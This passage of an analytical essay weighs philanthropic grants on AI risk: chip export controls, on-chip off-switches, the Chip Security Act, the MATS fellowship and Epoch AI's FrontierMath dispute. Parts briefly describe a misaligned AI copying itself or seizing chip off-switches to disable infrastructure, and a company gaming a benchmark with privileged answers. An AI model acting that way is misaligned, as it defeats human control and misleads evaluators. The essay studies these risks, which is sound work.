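Export controls ban sales of chips or chipmaking machines to certain countries, or require a licence for each sale. The United States introduced them for advanced AI chips in 2022.

Reporting thresholds require developers or cloud providers to tell the government about training runs above a set size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and at 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act also uses a threshold, set at 10²⁵ operations.

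Other tools are built into the chip itself. A chip's location can be checked by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the sender. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two further mechanisms. Verification uses a protected part of the chip to let an outsider confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used, without seeing the data. An operating licence stops the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a digital key. Sastry and colleagues add a way to limit a chip's communication with chips outside an approved group, so that a buyer can run small jobs but can't link thousands of chips to train a leading model.

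An international agreement could combine these mechanisms. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a device on each AI chip that would check compliance with an agreement between countries and keep everything else private. The design would be open source so each country could inspect it. It would also have to resist tampering, even by governments.

| Tool | Case under loss of control | Case under misuse | Case under power concentration | How it could do harm |
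| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Fewer developers near the frontier, and more time for safety work | Hostile states find it harder to train models for attacks | A repressive government gets fewer chips | Rivals race harder, and the exporting country gains power |
| Reporting thresholds | Officials hear about a risky run before it ends | Officials know which models need safeguards | Legislators learn who is building the strongest systems | Officials keep the reports secret, or rivals steal them |
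| Location checks | Inspectors can find the chips that a pause has to cover | Smuggling becomes harder | Outsiders might discover a hidden data centre | One government gets a map of the world's AI chips |
| Operating licences and off-switches | Somebody can stop a runaway system | Officials can cut off a user who is preparing an attack | If several parties hold keys, no one of them can act alone | A single key-holder can disable its opponents |
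| Verification of an agreement | Countries can pause together without trusting each other | Countries can enforce a shared ban on dangerous training | Each country can check that no other is secretly pulling ahead | The agreement preserves the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts |

Gradual disempowerment has no column because these tools barely affect it. A firm breaks no rule by handing its decisions to AI on registered chips, in a permitted country and with a valid licence. A funder who fears that outcome might still welcome controls because they slow AI development overall, but would have to weigh the delay against the power the controls would give governments.

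### Why training thresholds are weakening

A threshold works if the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous the model is. Sastry and colleagues saw problems with this in 2024. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability each year, and specialised models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, so it would have fallen below even the biological threshold. Cheap changes after training can also make a model more dangerous. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released publicly.

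Running models has since become a bigger part of the problem. Developers get better results by letting a model work longer on each task, and they can run many copies at once, as OpenAI did with the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident. A company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American reporting threshold, and then use 4 × 10²⁶ operations to run copies of it on AI research. That research would use four times the threshold and could be riskier than the training, but the company would not have to report either.

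Sastry and colleagues partly defend thresholds, arguing that as long as more computing keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will still come from a few very large training runs, so a threshold will still cover the companies that train them. How much this reassures a funder depends on the threat model. It is fairly reassuring to a funder who fears loss of control, since the strongest systems are the most likely to escape, though that funder would also want reports on how companies use models internally. It does little to reassure a funder worried about misuse, because a model that can help make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after better ones appear, and in a few years a much smaller run will produce its equal.

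Funders who fear power concentration should care less about training runs than about who owns the chips and what share of them one group controls. A would-be dictator who wants to replace officials and soldiers with AI needs enough chips to run millions of copies, however much compute it took to train the model. A grant to "update compute thresholds" would satisfy all three funders at first, but they would disagree once someone drafted the new rule.

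### Export controls and the race with China

One argument for export controls is that they lower the risk of losing control of AI. If Chinese developers are far behind, American developers can slow down when a system looks dangerous. China does seem short of chips. A Hudson Institute piece, which supports controls partly as a way to keep America dominant, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 advanced chips in 2026, counted as equivalents of one Nvidia model, against 6.89 million for the United States.

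But a lead protects only if the leader uses it to slow down, and the export controls had another purpose from the start. In September 2022, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that America needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. A government with that goal has no reason to give up any of its lead for caution. The controls could still improve safety by accident, but a funder who supports them for that reason is relying on American companies and officials to choose caution later.

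Critics think export controls make the race worse. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that scarcity will increase AI investment inside China. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls could eventually lead China to build a supply chain with no American involvement. American rules would then no longer reach Chinese chips, and a future agreement to limit AI would be harder to verify. An 80,000 Hours interview on AI in China also raised the possibility that Chinese leaders might consider a nuclear strike to prevent permanent American dominance.

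Events in 2026 count partly against the critics. In January the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff on those that passed through the country. None of the listed conditions concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train.

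Beijing then held back many of the chips. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, which has been encouraging its companies to use Chinese processors. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* similarly argues that Beijing wants to keep buying the best American chips while it builds its own. If so, looser controls won't do much to stop China from developing a separate supply chain. But China chose this strategy after several years of American restrictions, so nobody can tell whether it would have done the same without them.

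The controls also have gaps. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, before the controls began. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China.

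On November 16th the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The next day Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

The remote-access rule raises a question on which supporters of compute governance could reasonably disagree. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who both worked on the 2024 paper with Sastry, have argued in an article for CNAS that America should rent chips to China instead of selling them. A cloud provider can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off, while a seller can do neither once the chips have left. Funders who mainly fear an accident in a Chinese laboratory might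 prefer renting for this reason, at least through American providers. Funders who fear what the Chinese state would do with AI would rather it had no access at all. An 80,000 Hours article in November argued that Washington could close most of China's access to American chips with powers it already has.

### Who holds the off-switch

Remote off-switches are easiest to justify as a defence against misuse. If officials find that a buyer obtained chips illegally or is using them to prepare an attack, they can shut the chips down by letting the operating licence lapse, without sending police to the data centre.

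The same mechanism would be very useful to someone seizing power. A government that controlled the keys could disable the chips of an opposition party, a newspaper or an AI company that had refused an order. The damage would grow as AI did more of an institution's work, because the institution would be less able to function without it. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote enforcement could enable abuse of power and think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

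They also point out that a misaligned AI system could take over the mechanism and use it to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure. An off-switch meant to stop a rogue system could instead let it shut down computers its opponents depend on, so even a funder who cares only about loss of control can't assume that the switch helps.

One remedy, described by Sastry and colleagues, is to build chips that start a large job only after several parties approve it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Those parties might include a regulator, independent auditors and an international body. But they doubt that this would fully solve the problem, because each party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress.

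*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions approval by multiple parties as an option, but mainly proposes making the off-switch hard to bypass. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks that independently check for permission, so an attacker couldn't get round the system by defeating just one. This helps if the key-holder is trustworthy, but if the key-holder is the danger, an off-switch that nobody can bypass is much worse than one a skilled engineer could remove. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) has a similar problem, since it proposes letting decision-makers change the rules without changing the hardware. This would let a treaty keep up with new dangers, but would also let a later government add restrictions that no signatory had agreed to.

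Funders can influence these choices while the work is still research. Someone who fears loss of control may want a switch that one agency can use within minutes, because an AI system could copy itself before a committee reached a decision, while someone who fears a coup will accept a slower switch if courts or foreign governments hold some of the keys. In the worked example, Funder B narrowly opposed the grant because of the harm from state control, and a design that cut that harm from 6 units to 5 would be enough to change B's mind. But a grant for "on-chip mechanisms" that doesn't specify who holds the keys leaves that decision to engineers, or to the government that eventually buys the design.

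### Verifying a pause or enforcing a lead

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which SFF funds, works on how governments could halt the development of dangerous AI. Its threat model is mostly loss of control. In 2025 the team drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and checks compliance by tracking chips and their use. Groups that campaign for a pause need something like this, because neither country would stop unless it could see that the other had stopped. SFF's prize for mutual inspection addresses the same problem.

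Enforcing a ban on some AI training would require a list of where the chips are, a limit on how many can work together, and a way to detect or stop the banned training. Export controls need much the same tools. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), whose lead author works at Longview Philanthropy, covers location checks and limits on linked chips, and suggests that the checks could make export controls better targeted and cheaper for chip owners to comply with. Researchers can therefore develop one set of mechanisms and truthfully describe it to safety funders as a way to cooperate with China and to defence officials as a way to compete with it.

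Whether the mechanisms support a pause or an American lead depends on how governments apply them. In a pause, the rules cover American chips as well as exported ones, both sides can inspect the mechanism, and neither can change the rules alone. If only exported chips carry the mechanism and Washington sets the terms, it can restrain only other countries.

Even an equal agreement could favour one side, depending on what it limits. If it freezes the number of chips, America keeps its present advantage indefinitely. If it limits the size of training runs, China can catch up to the limit while American companies are held at it. A funder who fears loss of control could accept either version, since both stop the largest runs, although China is much more likely to sign a limit on training runs. A funder who fears a Chinese dictatorship would prefer the chip freeze. One who fears concentrated power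 in any country would like the limit on training runs, but might worry about giving an international body authority over the whole field. Sastry and colleagues call controlling the pace of AI a sweeping power that society rarely gives to policymakers.

### From on-chip research to the Chip Security Act

Coefficient Giving's support for CNAS and RAND paid partly for research into on-chip enforcement. In a 2024 working paper, RAND examined a licence that expires unless the owner renews it and a limit on which chips can work together. CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated in a January 2024 report that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure the necessary hardware against tampering.

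CNAS said its mechanisms could first help enforce export controls and later support international agreements or rules on training. It also suggested that the government promise chip companies access to foreign markets if they built in the security features. Better enforcement would then allow narrower controls, which would hurt American firms less. In a December 2024 follow-up for CNAS (2024), Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri argued that the existing controls were hard to enforce and that smugglers could evade them through shell companies.

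Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act five months later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* links the bill to smuggling, including an allegation that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In September 2026 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another Coefficient Giving grantee, concluded that having chips signal their location was also the cheapest way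 to comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

The bill gained support in November, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States for alleged chip smuggling, and says that it complies with export law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The defence bill still has to pass. A Brookings fellow told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has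 Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in it because he wants the military spending.

The grants don't deserve credit for the bill, because smuggling had become a public scandal and members of Congress who want to compete with China would probably have looked for a way to track chips anyway. The research may still have given them a workable proposal sooner, and it made the industry's claim that tracking was impossible harder to believe.

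The bill carries out only CNAS's first stage, directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, summarised this part as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The tracking doesn't cover chips that stay in America, so it can't verify a pause, and it gives outsiders no new way to watch American companies or government. Congress has also left out CNAS's bargain by pairing tracking with broader sales bans.

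This rule mainly addresses the threat that China will catch up, which isn't one of the four threat models. That threat overlaps with misuse if the feared attacker is the Chinese state, and with power concentration if the feared dictatorship is Chinese. A funder who fears loss of control should value the rule only to the extent that fewer competitors would slow the race or that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. The rule mostly doesn't affect terrorists, because they can rent access to a model or download one without owning a data centre.

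The funders also have no say over how the department uses its new powers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. His bureau would probably handle the location data. An administration eager to sell chips could neglect the tracking, and one that wanted leverage over allies could use it to find out where their AI capacity is.

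Defenders of the grants can still argue that tracking is a first step, since governments could later use the same location hardware to check a treaty. CNAS argued that chip companies could install its mechanisms before anyone uses them. But Congress may take the next step before any treaty exists. The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it, and Foster plans a bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it connects. A funder who fears a coup should decide whether to support that bill based on who issues the licences and who can revoke them.

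## Training researchers and publishing data: MATS and Epoch AI

MATS, which trains researchers, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, illustrate the kinds of work that Open Philanthropy favoured because it was uncertain about the risks. A funder of off-switches for chips can at least ask who will hold the key, but trained people can take any job they like and anyone can use published data.

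### What a MATS place pays for

MATS is a fellowship for people entering AI safety research. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, its initials first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Participants, called scholars, each do a research project under an experienced mentor and attend seminars. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 63 scholars shared 20 mentors that winter, and that 48% of the scholars were still studying for a degree. MATS staff also help scholars manage their work. Scholars in the previous summer's round estimated that this support had gained them 22 productive hours on average.

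Some scholars stay on for an extension. In spring 2024, those in London formally visited Google DeepMind, where they met its safety researchers and pitched them projects, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, has said the program accepts about 15% of applicants. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him, gives the number of alumni as 446.

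The cost of a place is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program* puts it at $27,000 for 12 weeks, but the page is machine-written and counts only 213 alumni, so the figure is probably old and may never have been right. It is plausible, though, because the stipend alone would come to $14,400 for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week and $30 an hour, the rate MATS set for the winter of 2023–24 after cutting it from $40. If $27,000 is about right, SFF's $289,000 in 2025 paid for roughly 11 places.

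### How many alumni stay in the field

Coefficient Giving supports its case for MATS with one number, the 80% of alumni who MATS says go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies or in the US government. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain how MATS arrived at the number.

An earlier MATS analysis reached a similar total, 78%, by adding the 49% of alumni who were working or interning on alignment or control to the 29% who were researching alignment independently. An independent researcher may be living on a short grant until they find a job, so the 49% is the better measure for a funder who wants to know how many people the programme has placed.

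MATS asks alumni about their careers, and not all of them answer. Its survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, most of them from recent cohorts. If MATS had about 446 alumni by then, 28% of them answered. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that alumni chose whether to take part and that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful ones. It isn't clear whether the 80% figure comes from this survey, but a similar survey could produce a figure far from the true share. With a 28% response rate, if 80% of respondents worked in AI safety and 40% of other alumni did, the true share would be 51%.

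*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count, gives some reassurance. It examined the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that the average fellowship kept people in the field at about the rate MATS reports. The author worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety, and advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide. People who have left the field are also probably less likely to list the fellowship on LinkedIn, which would bias the count towards those who stayed.

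Neither source shows how many alumni would have worked in AI safety without MATS. With so many applicants for each place, MATS can pick people who were already heading into the field. Kidd answers that many of the people MATS rejects are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. He thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically have to move to a research hub and hope a mentor replies to their emails. Scholars who already had experience in AI safety generally told MATS that the programme was much better than their other options, or that it was critical for finding collaborators. Kidd, who runs the programme, accepts that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

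The answer greatly changes the cost of each person the programme adds to AI safety. Suppose the uncertain figure of $27,000 per scholar is right and 80 of every 100 scholars end up in the field. If 50 would have done so anyway, the programme adds 30 people at $90,000 each. If 70 would have, it adds 10 at $270,000 each. MATS could better estimate how many would have entered anyway by comparing the people it only just admitted with those it only just rejected.

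BlueDot Impact, whose courses come earlier in a career and take many more people, has even less data on outcomes. Coefficient Giving mentions former students at the United Nations, the UK AI Safety Institute and major AI companies, but not how many students did this well. It also gives the same figure, more than 4,500, for people enrolled and people trained, which would match only if nobody dropped out.

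### Alumni at AI companies

Nobody seems to have published the share of MATS alumni who work at leading AI companies, broken down by company and role. A reader of the LinkedIn study called this the biggest unanswered question about fellowships. The study found that most people who stayed in AI safety worked for non-profits. But some of the nine fellowships it covered were for journalists and policy researchers, so the share working at companies is probably higher among MATS alumni than across all nine.

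The earlier MATS analysis found that 1.4% of alumni had gone into capabilities work, which means improving AI systems instead of making them safer. That was about one for every 56 in safety. More recently, a MATS staff member wrote that the programme's career data show one in capabilities for every eight in safety. Later cohorts may have made different choices, some older alumni may have switched to capabilities, or the earlier figure may have missed people who didn't want to report such a job, and any of these would matter to a funder.

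MATS's defenders argue that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable. One gave a hypothetical example in which the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. In this example, training improves the ratio as long as fewer than ten people join capabilities for each one who joins safety. The MATS staff member guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but thought ten was also a reasonable estimate.

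This argument assumes that danger depends on the ratio. If it depends instead on how soon powerful systems arrive, then 500 more people building them is bad whatever happens to the ratio. The argument also assumes that one can tell the two kinds of work apart, which is often difficult at an AI company. Getting a model to follow instructions reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model easier to sell. One critic worried that each safety method would be good enough to release the next model but never good enough for the one after it. If companies always deploy systems slightly more powerful than their methods can handle, better methods only lead them to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

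A defender can reply that somebody will build the systems anyway, and that it is better to have people inside who know what could go wrong. The value of a placement then depends on whether the safety team can change what the company does. Suppose an alumnus on the team does 10 units of good if it can. If it can't, they do 5 units of harm, because their work speeds up the product and their presence makes the company look responsible. The placement does more good than harm only if the team has better than a one-in-three chance of changing the company's decisions. Two funders who both put loss of control first could disagree about that chance, and therefore about whether the same placement was a success.

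The placement usually looks good to a funder who fears misuse, because company staff build the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Its effect on power concentration is harder to judge. If the alumnus helps make AI systems obey their owner, that removes one obstacle to a coup by the owner. But a company with many employees who worry about AI may have more who would refuse to take part or would go to the press. Muehlhauser has written that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers at AI companies, which suggests he sees some value in having such people there.

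Working for a non-profit doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Longterm Wiki credits MATS alumni with founding organisations such as Apollo Research. Apollo's staff now work inside OpenAI on restrictive terms and may also lend the company credibility.

### Whether the mentors already rank the risks

A funder who supports MATS does not have to rank the threats, but MATS has to choose mentors, and each mentor has a subject. With 63 scholars and 20 mentors, each mentor takes about three scholars. If MATS replaced four mentors who study deceptive models with four who study coups, about a dozen scholars in that round would learn about a different problem, and some of them would probably spend years on it.

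To inform these choices and keep the programme in line with what safety teams needed, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, policy experts and funders in the winter and spring of 2024. In their write-up, yams, Jones and colleagues explain that the field had become too large for a few people to track by intuition. Asking employers whom they want to hire is sensible for a training programme because it improves trainees' chances of getting jobs.

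Employers can hire only for the work that funders pay for. Coefficient Giving's grants to Resolution and Redwood will create jobs for people who study loss of control. If MATS then trains people for those jobs, a training grant that looks neutral between threats will still reflect the funder's ranking of them. There are hardly any jobs for people who study gradual disempowerment, so a survey of employers will find little demand for them, whether or not the danger is real. This pattern will continue unless somebody pays for a few mentors in subjects that nobody is hiring for yet.

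The survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security also gives some reason to doubt that field leaders want more technical safety researchers, which is mostly what MATS produces. Attendees saw talent as the main constraint, but only 15% chose technical safety research when the organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources. It ranked 10th of 14 options, while advocacy and policy came near the top. One respondent wrote that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", which they thought was fine, but they wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start organisations. A funder can agree that talent is scarce and still think that MATS, where nearly half of the scholars are students, is training the wrong people.

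### Epoch AI's data and its donors

Epoch AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, measures AI progress. It publishes data on the computing power behind AI models, on their abilities and on the data centres that run them. Companies have little commercial reason to publish such data. The UK government and the International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch's work.

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totaling $47.8 million. Most of the money was for general support, so Epoch could decide how to spend it. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025 through a donor-advised fund. SFF's 2025 list doesn't include Epoch, so anyone comparing only the published grant rounds would miss that the field's two largest donors both supported it. SFF recommended two smaller grants to Epoch in 2026.

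Epoch also has contracts or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which are among the companies it measures. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it will have more money if AI grows quickly, which is when it expects its work to matter most. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies. For example, it might estimate how many developers a computing power threshold would cover without saying whether the threshold was wise. Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and it accepts that many of its projects may help to advance AI.

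People with opposite views use Epoch's work. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has pointed out that both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* rely heavily on it, although he disagrees with both. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the race to build AI could end in human extinction. In the essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner urges America to keep its lead over China. In January 2025 he gave $200,000 through Manifund for an Epoch benchmark.

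Data on the speed of AI progress could also help settle when AGI will arrive, the question that divided the summit's attendees over misaligned AI. Only 22% of them put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or more, but 73% did for 2035. Good trend data should bring their estimates closer together, which would help funders decide where to put the next dollar more than another general argument would. One early grant seems to have had a similar aim. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records $188,558 for Epoch's work on big-picture questions about AI, less than half a percent of the funder's total giving to Epoch.

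### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

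In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in a public post that most contributors had not known of OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the contractor also wrote that contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most believed only Epoch would use them. Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics student, said six of the mathematicians had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known OpenAI had privileged access.

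Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically, and without naming the company. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch did need permission to name OpenAI in public, and had asked for it before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting o3.

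According to the same statement, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but could not share them without OpenAI's written consent. In January Epoch was still finishing the 50, so it could not yet check o3's score independently. Its lead mathematician said he personally believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it.

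Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics objected that a company with a test and its answers can benefit without training on them, by scoring every experimental version of a model and keeping whatever changes raise the score. An outside tester who scores only the finished model gives the company much less help. On this view, mathematicians who thought they were building a warning system had given OpenAI a research tool. One defender of the project expected the benefit of informing the public to outweigh some acceleration. Another commenter doubted that 300 problems mattered much to a company with so many other hard problems to train on.

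The critics' wider charge was that safety money had sped up AI. This is only partly true of the benchmark, since OpenAI paid for the problems. Epoch said that it had approached several potential funders first, and that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential. But philanthropists funded Epoch itself. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.1 million in general support in April 2024, and without money like that Epoch would have had fewer staff to run the project, and mathematicians would have had less reason to trust it.

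An outsider estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is right, a single philanthropic grant could have kept OpenAI from getting the problems, and it would have been small compared with the $25 million Open Philanthropy granted through its own call for benchmarks. There is no record of whether Epoch proposed such a grant to Open Philanthropy.

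### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize. It would build tests, training data and simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn by trial and error to do people's jobs. Its stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". The founders expected this to bring enormous abundance and wanted it as soon as possible. Barnett said they were betting that most of AI's value would come from broad automation and not from "geniuses in a data center".

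Epoch wished the founders well on social media, and critics treated this as an endorsement. The next day, in *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W worried about a repeat of Anthropic, in which people connected to effective altruism start a company that ends up making AI more capable. One critic suspected that Open Philanthropy's money had supported early work on the company through the founders' salaries. This critic found that the founders had researched the effects of automation at Epoch, but found no evidence that they had worked on automating jobs there. Another argued that building AI that does every job necessarily speeds up the arrival of AI that does AI research.

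Barnett and his colleagues had not hidden their views. They had spent hours on podcasts explaining why they found the usual arguments for expecting an AI takeover unconvincing, and if they were right, founding Mechanize was reasonable. Their defenders also objected to the word "betrayal", because nobody had shown that the three had broken a promise. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, called Epoch an AI governance institution, and some of the critics had thought of it as a safety organisation. The defenders replied that it had only ever claimed to study AI.

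Sevilla stayed at Epoch. He wrote that he had helped start it to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and that he had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He stressed that these were his personal views and that Epoch's staff held many others, and he thought this variety improved its forecasts. He put the chance that AI turns out badly for humanity at 15%. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment. He opposed export controls and favoured faster development.

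These statements amount to a different risk ranking from that of Epoch's main funder, which was most interested in misalignment and had paid for research on enforcing export controls. Sevilla also differs from many safety funders on a question that evidence, including better data on AI progress, can't settle. He wrote that if waiting 100 years would cut the risk from 15% to 1%, he still wouldn't accept the delay, because almost everyone he knows would be dead by then. Critics called this selfish. A more charitable reading is that he gives more weight to people alive now than to future generations, as many thoughtful people do.

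Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Mechanize. A few months earlier, Muehlhauser had written that it was normal for grantees to disagree with their funder, and that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including the idea that AI poses catastrophic risks. The clearest sign of how the funder reacted is in Epoch's list of donations.

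| Date | Event | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Epoch announces FrontierMath without naming OpenAI | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI presents o3, and Epoch thanks it for its support | None |
| January 2025 | Besiroglu apologises, and Epoch publishes the terms | None |
| March 2025 | | $70,000 to improve FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | Three of Epoch's staff announce Mechanize | $8.5 million for general support |
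| March–July 2026 | | $3.3 million for a data-centre tracker and computing costs |
| October 2026 | | $22.7 million for general support |

The funder may have decided on the April 2025 grant before it knew about Mechanize, but it certainly knew by October 2025, when it listed Epoch among its successes. The grant a year later, nearly half of everything it has given Epoch, is hard to read as anything but approval of the work. It doesn't show whether the funder thought the critics were wrong about acceleration, or thought they were right but that the work's benefits outweighed the harm.

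Some commenters thought donors had a claim on their money if an organisation's views changed after they gave it. In February 2023, Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, a long time in AI. But donors who wanted a say in the staff's views would have had to ask for it in 2023. Those who paid for data received it, and the views that changed were those of individuals.

### What a funder can ask for

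MATS and Epoch both provide something accurate or useful and leave other people to decide what to do with it, so the effect on risk depends on who those people are. Suppose 100 people act on an Epoch dataset, and each makes catastrophe slightly more or slightly less likely by the same amount. A funder who thinks 60 of them will act cautiously should pay for the data, while one who thinks 60 will race ahead should not, even if both funders fear the same threat. Considering several threats doesn't protect a funder from misjudging the users, because that mistake affects the grant's estimated value under every threat model.

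Money also pulls the people who use this training and data toward building AI. Someone who studies AI progress and concludes that automation will be wonderful can raise investment to bring it about, while someone who concludes that it will be a disaster usually has to look for a grant. Companies can pay MATS graduates more than most non-profits can. Even an impartial programme will therefore send more people into building AI than into slowing it down, unless its graduates care about more than pay, as many evidently do.

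Funders could still set conditions without choosing a threat model. They could ask MATS to publish each cohort's employers and roles after one year and again after three, using public profiles to trace those who don't answer. A benchmark's funder could insist that no AI company own the problems or see the answers. Epoch has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. That deals with the secrecy, but Epoch could still sell access. In January 2025, commenters asked about a computer-use benchmark Epoch was then planning. An employee's best guess was that it would stay private as far as was feasible, but the employee said this was not a public commitment.

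No condition of this kind would have kept Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil at Epoch. A funder could have tried to prevent something like Mechanize by insisting that Epoch hire only people worried about AI, but the data would have been worth less. Funders pay for Epoch's work partly because sceptics and governments believe it, and they have more reason to believe an organisation whose staff disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

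## Policy fellowships: the Horizon Institute

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, asks people to trust it for much the same reason. It pays people who understand AI or biotechnology to work in the US government and think tanks. It says its fellows hold a wide range of views and that it doesn't tell them which policies to support. The programme began in 2022 as Open Philanthropy's own fellowship, and by 2023 critics were questioning its neutrality.

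### How the fellowship works

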